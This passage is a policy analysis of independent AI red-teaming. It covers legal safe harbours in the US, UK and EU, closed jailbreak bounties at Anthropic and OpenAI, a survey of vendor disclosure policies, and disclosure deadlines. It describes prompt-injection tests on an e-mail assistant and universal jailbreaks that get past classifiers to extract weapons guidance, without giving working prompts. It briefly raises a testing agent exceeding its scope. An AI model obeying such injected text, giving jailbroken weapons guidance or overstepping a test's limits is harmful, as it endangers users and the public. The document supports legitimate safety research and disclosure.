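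In return, researchers would follow rules of engagement much like OpenAI's, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who followed these terms could qualify, whether a student or a professor.

When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves the decision about whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because a company that can declare a critic's work to be in bad faith can withdraw the protection just when she needs it.

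The technical safe harbour is harder to run than the legal one because a vendor who sees a jailbreak in its logs can't easily tell whether a researcher or a criminal typed it. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the vendor could keep suspending suspicious accounts but give reasons and a fair appeal. Vetting would again require researchers to get permission, though from an organisation with less reason to avoid bad news, and could exclude those without a university affiliation. An appeals process would be open to everyone, but researchers would remain locked out until their appeals were decided.

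*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by a larger group of 34 people from fields including machine learning, law and security, develops these ideas. Longpre and Appel, two of its authors, summarise the proposals. Researchers would fill out a standard report with the system tested, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Vendors would publish rules of engagement, accept anonymous reports and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass reports to other affected companies.

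Under the paper's safe harbour, a vendor would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken the rules of engagement, so she wouldn't have to prove her good intentions. A vendor who had never heard of her could check what she did by comparing the times in her standard report with its own logs. According to the paper, ordinary terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter research even if the vendor never meant them to, so a general statement of support for researchers isn't enough.

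### Three separate legal risks in the United States

If the researcher tests the e-mail assistant without permission, she could break her contract with the vendor, a computer-crime law and a copyright law. Protection against one of these risks doesn't necessarily cover the others.

| Risk | Who can act against her | What could protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vendor's terms | The vendor can close her account or sue | A waiver from the vendor |
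| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The vendor can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges | The vendor's authorisation; for federal charges, the Justice Department's policy |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Companies can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges in some cases | A copyright exemption; a promise not to sue |

The vendor's terms are a private agreement. If they forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, the vendor can enforce them against a researcher even if she has harmed nobody and broken no criminal law. A prosecutor has to show that she violated a statute.

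The most relevant statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986), which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. It is difficult to apply to AI because a researcher with a valid account can send ordinary text that makes the assistant do something its vendor never intended. Longpre and colleagues say the legal analysis of such attacks is complicated, and they give an example of how a company might use the uncertainty. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

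In 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under this act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. A careful test of the e-mail assistant fits this description fairly well.

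However, the policy guides only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own similar laws. The department could also withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a statute, which is one reason Longpre and colleagues suggest that protection from prosecution may need to be written into law. The policy's focus on security is a particular problem for AI. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of bias, for example, may not count as security research.

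Good faith also doesn't make every output legal. In some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly generate certain material, particularly images and videos, even to test a model's safeguards, and a vendor can't exempt a researcher from that law.

The third risk comes from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Someone who is allowed to use a computer could still break this rule by bypassing a lock on its software. Companies can sue over violations, and wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be crimes.

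Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it. She concluded that the supporters' problems came from companies' control of their platforms and not from copyright law, so an exemption wouldn't solve them (Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). The Library of Congress (2024) issued the final rule without the exemption.

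Perlmutter's reasoning fits what Longpre and colleagues found about account bans, because a copyright exemption wouldn't oblige Midjourney to restore anyone's account. But an exemption would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit. The lack of one doesn't make AI research illegal, but a researcher has to judge, or pay a lawyer to judge, whether her method counts as circumvention. The current exemptions last until October 2027. For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026.

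### The law in Britain and the European Union

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, has no equivalent of the Justice Department's policy. It makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and good intentions are not a defence. In 2025, the security consultant Simon Whittaker described how police had come to his door after someone wrongly linked his research to the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack.

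Reform of the Computer Misuse Act has been slow. The government began reviewing the act in 2021. In January 2026, Holmes described in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* the amendments that he and colleagues had proposed in the House of Lords to give legitimate researchers a legal defence. In May, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included reform of the act in the National Security Bill. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* quotes a promise to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", but that doesn't settle who would qualify for protection, and researchers can't rely on a defence until it becomes law.

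The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, has proposed a legal defence for researchers. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) lists its conditions, including that the benefits of the researcher's work outweigh the potential harm and that she take all reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The defence would help her win in court, but she might still be investigated or tried.

Portugal went further in 2025 by protecting good-faith security work even if the researcher had no explicit permission. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or flood a service with traffic, and they must delete any data they obtained within 10 days of the problem being fixed. The law also allows for the possibility that a legitimate test will go further than the researcher expected. Like the American policy, it protects people who look for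 vulnerabilities, so it may not cover those who study biased or dangerous answers.

Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to describe their internal or external adversarial testing to regulators. This requirement could encourage developers to invite outside testers, but it doesn't by itself protect people who test uninvited.

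### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

While governments decide what to do, vendors can authorise research themselves. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January to give vendors standard wording for this. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised research.

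HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, covers security research on websites, software and other conventional systems. Both it and IBM's policy (2025) define that research in much the same words as the Justice Department. A jailbreak that produces a forbidden answer without giving anyone access to data might not count as security research under such a definition. HackerOne's newer AI safe harbour explicitly covers research on model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. A company can adopt either safe harbour or both.

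Under the guidelines, a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should consult best practices and standards. The company also can't withdraw protection retroactively. This is better for researchers than the discretion that Meta and Anthropic once reserved, but the guidelines don't name an independent body to settle disputes.

Adopting the safe harbour doesn't expand the list of systems a researcher may test. A vendor could display HackerOne's badge and still leave its e-mail assistant out of scope. Longpre and colleagues also wanted vendors to restore suspended accounts as well as promise not to sue, but HackerOne's summary of the commitments doesn't include restoring accounts.

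It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the UK Ministry of Defence among the organisations that trust HackerOne, but doesn't say that any of them has adopted it. Adoption of the older version gives a rough idea of how fast the AI version might spread. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted the older version in 171 of the 590 programmes (29 per cent) that one researcher's account could see in May, but pwnkit didn't publish the underlying data. HackerOne now turns the older version on by default for new programmes, whereas companies must opt in to the AI version, which may slow its spread.

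A company can only make promises about systems it owns or controls. An e-mail assistant, for example, might run on another developer's model and read messages stored by a separate e-mail provider, neither of which has agreed to anything. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, partly solves this problem in its bug bounty. Before passing details of a report to an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit to not suing her. It shares her name only with her written permission. The commitment lowers the risk of a lawsuit, but the third party has to agree to it.

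A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either, because a company can't waive the state's power to bring charges. The promise could still help, because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorised. A public statement that the research was authorised would make it harder to argue that the researcher broke into that company's systems. It wouldn't help her with another company's systems or with illegal content.

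### Where supporters of independent testing draw the line

The main objection to independent testing is that experiments on live products can expose other users' data, disrupt the service or resemble a real attack. The strength of this objection depends on what the researcher does, as three tests of the e-mail assistant show.

In the first test, the researcher types a jailbreak into her own session and reads the answer. She doesn't touch another customer's account, and a few dozen prompts won't slow the service. She may be breaking the vendor's terms, but she needs no one else's permission. This is the easiest test for supporters of independent testing to defend, and Longpre and colleagues' safe harbours would cover it. Some risk remains, because models can leak private information from their training data and some outputs are illegal to generate. The vendor may also mistake her for a criminal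 and close her account, which would hurt her more than anyone else.

The second test is a prompt injection between two accounts she owns. She sends the hidden sentences from one account to the other, where the assistant has access only to documents she has made up. If it forwards one, she has shown that the attack works on the real product without using anyone else's data. However, the vendor's security staff may see a document leaving an account because of a hidden message and spend hours investigating. She can make this less likely by running few trials, recording their times and telling the vendor which accounts are hers. There is also a small chance that the assistant does something unexpected, such as sending the document to someone else's address, but this should do little harm because the document is invented. Supporters would generally accept this test too, provided she follows the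 rules on scope and disruption.

In the third test, she sends the hidden sentences to a stranger to see whether his assistant leaks a real document. *The Menlo Report* would ordinarily require his consent. Defenders of independent testing agree with its critics in this case. Longpre and colleagues would forbid researchers from intentionally accessing, modifying or using other people's data, so their safe harbours would not cover this test even if she meant well and reported the flaw the same day. She would also learn little from it, because the second test has already shown that the attack works.

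The word "intentionally" allows for accidents. Suppose the assistant has a second flaw, and during the test between her own accounts it returns a stranger's message. The proposed rules, like OpenAI's, would require her to stop and report it. She would lose the protection if she kept going to see how many more messages she could get, even though a larger number would make a more impressive report. This limit is harder to keep if she has an AI agent do the testing. After the Hugging Face attack, she can't be sure that an agent told to run the second test won't run the third.

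Some cases are borderline, such as a test on a shared workspace where colleagues might see the results. HackerOne's framework is meant to free researchers from having to ask permission, but it advises them to clarify doubtful conduct beforehand where possible.

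## Reporting in confidence on the vendor's terms

A vendor that lets researchers test its product may still forbid them to talk about what they find. Under the strictest terms, researchers must stay silent until the vendor permits them to speak, which it may never do. Such terms are easiest to defend when a finding would remain dangerous even after the vendor fixed the flaw.

### Findings that stay dangerous after a fix

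Suppose the researcher finds a universal jailbreak that makes a chatbot answer questions about biological weapons. Her evidence is the wording that got past the safeguards and the chatbot's answers. The vendor can block the wording, but the answers would still help someone who has never used the chatbot. By contrast, the hidden sentences that fool the e-mail assistant are of little use to an attacker once no assistant obeys them.

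The wording may also stay useful to attackers. A slightly altered version might get past the fix (it is disputed how far vendors can fix jailbreaks at all), and the original might still work on another company's model or an open-weight one.

Publication also does less good here than for ordinary software. Customers of a hosted chatbot have no fix to install, so they don't need to know how a jailbreak works to be protected from it. Other developers may need to know, but someone can tell them privately.

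The vendor can also choose testers it trusts and pay them. Payment matters because a working jailbreak may have other buyers. Anthropic hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and it lists its bounty as a safeguard alongside this monitoring.

Paying for jailbreaks is a recent practice. In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was then starting to test an invitation-only programme. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a later public challenge in which 339 people tried to get past eight levels of safeguards in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a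 single universal jailbreak. The vendor got a great deal of testing cheaply, for about $162 per participant, and most participants earned nothing.

### How a closed bounty works

In a closed bounty, the vendor selects the testers and pays them for findings they agree to keep secret. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026) and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (9 July 2026) give the current terms of the two main programmes for biological jailbreaks.

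People who want to test a system first apply to the vendor. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and they must already have a ChatGPT account. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and sends invitations through HackerOne.

She then signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April, had a one-sentence rule: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI (2025) used the same sentence for its first biological bounty in July 2025. The July 2026 terms still require an NDA, though the announcement doesn't reproduce the wording.

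Anthropic lets a tester reveal that the programme exists and that she belongs to it. Without its express consent, she may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme. She must also keep the test questions, the safeguards, the models and the other participants confidential. Anthropic may use, share and publish her submissions indefinitely.

Both companies set testers a narrow target. Anthropic gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same safeguards as its most advanced public one. Testers try to defeat the model's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI's April terms required a single prompt that would get answers to all five of the company's questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Its 2025 programme had used ten questions.

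The vendor judges the result and decides how much to pay for it. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to score how detailed and accurate the jailbroken answers are, and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It accepts only those that reveal substantial harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI doubled its reward in July from $25,000 to $50,000 and may pay smaller sums for partial successes. Its April terms promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed, so someone who succeeded second could have gone unpaid but still been bound by the NDA.

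### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic treats jailbreaks that help with hacking differently. Quartz (2026) reported around 1 July that the company would launch a HackerOne programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe its terms in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

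| | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, biological | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Publishing the jailbreak | Restricted by the NDA | With Anthropic's express consent | After coordinating the timing |
| Telling other vendors | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

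Anthropic takes a similar approach to ordinary security flaws. In the 7 May 2026 version of its public bounty policy, it supports researchers' "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks them to coordinate the timing. But they must wait for written confirmation before publishing, and Anthropic sets no deadline for giving it, so coordination can still leave the vendor with a veto. In its 2023 security policy, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report, but did not commit to doing so.

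Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly prompted the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its launch over its cyberattack capabilities, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The timing fits, since the channel opened as the model returned to service.

The type of danger could also explain part of the difference. When Anthropic announced the channel, it cited the security community's long-held view that responsibly publishing a software vulnerability helps defenders more than attackers. If a jailbroken model reveals a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can patch it, but there is no comparable way to protect people from a new pathogen. That is a reason to keep the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a tester should need consent to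 say, in general terms, that she found a biological jailbreak and the vendor fixed it.

### What 264 AI vendors accept

Most AI companies have much simpler arrangements. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, drawn from nine categories of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research company. To find each vendor's policy, they checked bug-bounty platforms, search engines, the vendor's website and any security.txt file, which lists where researchers should send reports.

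The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36 per cent. About 40 per cent of vendors ran a paid bounty, 16 per cent had a disclosure programme without rewards, and the rest of those with a channel gave only an e-mail address or similar contact. Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers sorted the relevant passages from those 48 by topic. Two researchers first sorted 100 passages separately and largely agreed.

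The results for particular flaws come from far fewer policies. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and 3 of those (27 per cent) put them in scope. Of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, 10 (71 per cent) put it in scope. Only about 1 per cent of all 264 vendors explicitly accepted jailbreaks, and 4 per cent prompt injections. If one more of the 11 policies had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have been 36 per cent instead of 27. Still, the contrast suggests that vendors who have considered both flaws are more willing to treat prompt injection as a security problem.

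Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles.

- Proactive vendors (46) clarify how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and offer guidance or examples. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to an ordinary policy, and 8 send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- Silent vendors (115) accept security reports but haven't updated their policies for AI. They may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, even though its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.
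- Restrictive vendors (103) either have no channel or refuse AI reports. The label makes this group look more hostile than it is, because 96 of them have no channel for any kind of flaw and only 7 explicitly turn AI reports away.

The 46 proactive vendors and the 7 that refuse AI reports add up to 53 whose policies deal with AI in some way, five more than the earlier count of 48. The difference may arise because a company can exclude an AI product from its bounty without naming any type of AI flaw.

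The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures. The incidents involved 47 of the vendors and ran to the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation another 15 per cent, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such content. Companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), which together made up less than 10 per cent of incidents.

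This comparison suggests that people who experience the most publicised harms often have no formal way to report them. It doesn't prove that vendors have the wrong priorities, because the database depends heavily on news coverage, and a chatbot's racist answer is more likely to enter it than a data leak that engineers quietly repaired. The policy data end in August 2025, and Piao and colleagues couldn't see the terms of private programmes, so the study may miss some vendors that pay for jailbreaks.

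### Why Google and others exclude jailbreaks

Google gives two of the clearest reasons that Piao and colleagues found. It argues in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who typed it, and that a complete fix may be impossible.

The argument about sessions helps explain why prompt injection does so much better. A prompt injection lets a stranger turn the e-mail assistant against its user, which looks like any other security breach, whereas someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting him has hurt nobody else. But the argument fails for biological weapons, because the victims would be people outside the session.

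OpenAI excluded problems with its models' behaviour from its bug bounty because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A conventional bounty pays for a bug that engineers can identify, repair and close. If one round of retraining stops some versions of a jailbreak and leaves others working, it is hard to decide which reports describe the same flaw and which deserve payment.

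Other vendors had more practical objections. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five, including Meta, excluded results that researchers couldn't reliably reproduce. GitHub accepted some low risks to keep its product usable.

The closed biological programmes avoid most of these difficulties by narrowing the task. A fixed set of questions makes the impact clear, and a jailbreak has to work on all or many of them. OpenAI runs such a programme itself, so its objection seems to apply mainly to open-ended bounties, not to all payments for jailbreaks.

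A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty may still want to hear about them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated 14 February 2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models but gives an e-mail address for jailbreaks. The May 2026 bounty policy does the same. The reporter gets no reward, and it may be unclear whether the company's safe harbour covers her.

Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that clicking "thumbs-down" on an answer produced no acknowledgement. The button may help Google count bad answers, but researchers can't use it to explain how a universal jailbreak works.

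### British guidance on safeguard bypasses

The British government has been more favourable to paying for jailbreaks. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, and AISI published advice on what they call safeguard bypasses. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* is about adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The agencies distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they drew on AISI's work evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest for attacks on AI agents.

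They recommend that a developer define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should also complete its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Otherwise it would pay people to find problems it could have found itself. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

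By these standards, OpenAI's five-question challenge had a clear target. The target of Anthropic's challenge is less clear because testers know the questions but not the rubric for grading the answers.

The agencies also warn that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Sorting and checking reports can take a lot of work, and a developer without mature security processes may mishandle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists questions the agencies left for further research, including how public programmes should be and how developers should handle attacks that transfer between models. The guidance therefore supports bounties but doesn't endorse the secrecy that now accompanies the best-paid ones.

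### Indefinite silence and unanswered reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote the most detailed criticism of that secrecy in August 2026. Both could gain from rules that gave testers more credit and freedom to publish, because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers. Their experience also gives them knowledge that few outsiders have, and readers can check their main complaint against the published terms.

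That complaint is about how long the confidentiality lasts. In traditional coordinated disclosure, a researcher usually waits a few months while the vendor prepares a fix. Anthropic's clause covers even resolved jailbreaks and has no end date, and OpenAI's April terms didn't include one either. The secrecy also hides how many universal jailbreaks testers find and how quickly the companies fix them, so outsiders can't tell whether a closed bounty is working.

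Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than public safety. This is hard to establish, because a clause that hides embarrassing results may also hide dangerous ones. The NDAs can also lead to more public disclosure if they drive testers away from private reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in their article why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead, but they don't measure how many would have reported privately under better terms.

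They also complain that if the researcher's biological jailbreak works on both companies' models, reporting it to Anthropic's closed programme may prevent her from warning OpenAI. Anthropic's general 2025 policy encourages separate reports to every affected organisation, and Anthropic promises both there and in its May 2026 policy never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. But these policies mainly concern conventional security flaws, and the closed programme has its own confidentiality rule. The agreement that testers sign may settle whether she can warn OpenAI, but a researcher who has only the published terms would have to ask Anthropic before warning anyone else. A single sentence permitting such warnings would remove the problem without making the jailbreak public.

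They also describe how Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. He had included screenshots with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. One case can't show how often this happens. The company might have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to find out and no agreed date after which he could speak publicly.

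Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that vendors may ignore reports partly because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. The motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence.

They overstate their case when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreak directly to developers. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), dated 16 March, links to a form where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that reveals information about biological threats. The form is less attractive than Anthropic's bounty because it doesn't come with a promise of a reply or payment.

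The vendors and their critics disagree less about what should stay confidential than the criticism suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover harmful answers and complete prompts, which are the most dangerous parts of a report. They want testers to be able to warn governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. In the longer term, they would have an independent clearinghouse coordinate reports. They still disagree with the vendors mainly about whether a researcher should ever be free to speak without the vendor's consent.

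## Reporting privately with a fixed publication deadline

A fixed deadline stops a vendor from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. The researcher reports the flaw privately and tells the vendor when she will publish it. The vendor has until then to prepare a fix, and it can't gain more time by refusing permission or ignoring her e-mails. If Barton-Cooper had announced a date when he wrote to xAI about his jailbreak, he would have known when he could speak publicly, even though the company never gave him a proper answer.

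The case for deadlines combines two older arguments, which Google (2010) set out on its security blog. Private reporting protects users while the vendor works on a fix. Immediate publication lets users take precautions if attackers already know about the flaw, and it pushes the vendor to act quickly. A researcher who sets a deadline keeps the details private at first, but the vendor is under pressure from the first day because it knows the details will be published.

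It is hard to tell how much faster vendors work because of a deadline. According to Security Magazine, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, said around the start of 2020 that vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of its findings within its 90-day limit. Vendors might have fixed many of these anyway, and they may take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger. Other companies were convinced enough to copy the approach, including Facebook, whose researchers did so in September 2020, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

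### Project Zero's 90+30 rule

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives two examples: a fix on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a fix on day 83 led to publication on day 113. If the vendor had no fix by day 90, Project Zero published anyway. Vendors knew these terms from the start, because Project Zero (2019) included them in every initial report.

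A vendor could ask for up to 14 more days, in which case Project Zero published on day 120. The policy counts the 120 days from when the flaw was "initially disclosed to the public", but this must be a mistake for "to the vendor", because otherwise the public would already have the details. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only 7 days.

In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcements named the vendor and product and gave the report date and deadline, but no technical details. Tim Willis, who announced the change, wanted to help companies that build on other companies' products. A phone maker, for example, may depend on a chip maker's driver, the software that operates the chip. After the chip maker writes a fix, users stay at risk until the phone maker adds it to an update and they install that update.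 Willis calls the delay before the phone maker adds the fix the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees the announcement can ask the chip maker about the flaw months before the details come out.

Willis said the announcements would not help attackers, because Project Zero would leave out anything it thought would materially help them find the flaw. But the product's name is still a small hint. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) is a public list that the team updates. On 3 November 2026, it showed 44 open reports within their deadlines. Of these, 33 were about Apple software, and most of those were about code that handles images. An attacker with an AI system that searches code could reasonably start with Apple's image-handling code.

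The list was also supposed to show how long a fix takes to reach people's devices. It gives a fix time for 57 reports from 2026, but it gives the date when a fix first protected a user's device for only 11 of them. Vendors had missed the deadline on six other reports and still had no fix. One concerned Samsung's software, and the other five concerned Google's Pixel phones and Android. Two of the Pixel reports dated from 17 March, so Google had gone 231 days without fixing flaws that its own team had found.

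### The policies of November 2026

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Project Zero abandoned the 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero calls the policy "Full X", where X is the number of days. It had used "Full 90" once before, in 2020.

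Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* gives the team's reasons, all of which involve large language models. Attackers can find and exploit flaws faster, and someone else is more likely to rediscover a flaw during the embargo. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so waiting another month to publish the details gives users little protection. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with each vendor about whether a flaw is fixed and whether extra days are due.

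Project Zero has dropped most of its old exceptions to the deadline. It still follows Google's shorter timetable if attackers are using a flaw, and it may publish early if someone else has revealed the details or if the vendor asks it to. It may also allow more time for some hardware flaws, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity, and after 45 days otherwise. The limit had been 90 days for both. The maintainer of an open-source project can ask for 14 more days if a fix is under way. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator, but the deadline will stay the same. For flaws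 that attackers are already using, the target is 7 days.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether severity should affect the publication deadline. Project Zero argues that attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. Anthropic gives serious flaws less time, presumably because they do more harm if attackers find them. But it says it will generally accept the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days to fix it.

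OpenAI has no default deadline for publishing the flaws it finds in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the explicit consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor doesn't answer, or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. A vendor therefore can't rely on silence to keep a flaw secret, but nobody outside OpenAI can predict when it will publish without consent. Although an overworked maintainer may prefer this flexibility, users can't plan for a publication date.

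Under a new bug bounty rule described in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish outsiders' reports that earn $10,000 or more, starting with those it receives on 1 December 2026. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least 7 days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits. Google hopes that people and AI agents will learn from the published reports, partly because it now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The rule doesn't pressure Google to fix flaws, since the 30-day wait starts only after a fix. Researchers can still publish unfixed flaws themselves, although Google asks for reasonable notice.

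### When the same flaw would become public

The table shows when the details of a flaw reported on day 0 would be published if the vendor fixed it on day 10, on day 47 or never. It assumes that no attacker is using the flaw and that nobody agrees to an extension or early publication.

| Policy | Fixed on day 10 | Fixed on day 47 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 40 | Day 77 | Day 90 |
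| Project Zero, Full 90 (now) | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, critical and high (reports from 1 January 2027) | Some details on day 10, all on day 40 | Some details on day 30, all by day 77 | Some details on day 30, no clear date for the rest |
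| Anthropic, other severities (reports from 1 January 2027) | Some details on day 10, all on day 40 | Some details on day 45, all by day 77 | Some details on day 45, no clear date for the rest |
| OpenAI | No set date | No set date | No set date |
| Google, reports that earn $10,000 or more | Day 40 or later | Day 77 or later | No automatic publication |

For now, Project Zero's new rule, Full 90, delays publication when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly. A flaw fixed on day 10 used to become public on day 40, but now it stays private until day 90 unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. Only vendors that take more than 60 days to release a fix have less time before publication than before. The rule becomes much harsher in 2028, when the details of a flaw that takes 47 days to fix will be published on day 30, 17 days before the fix.

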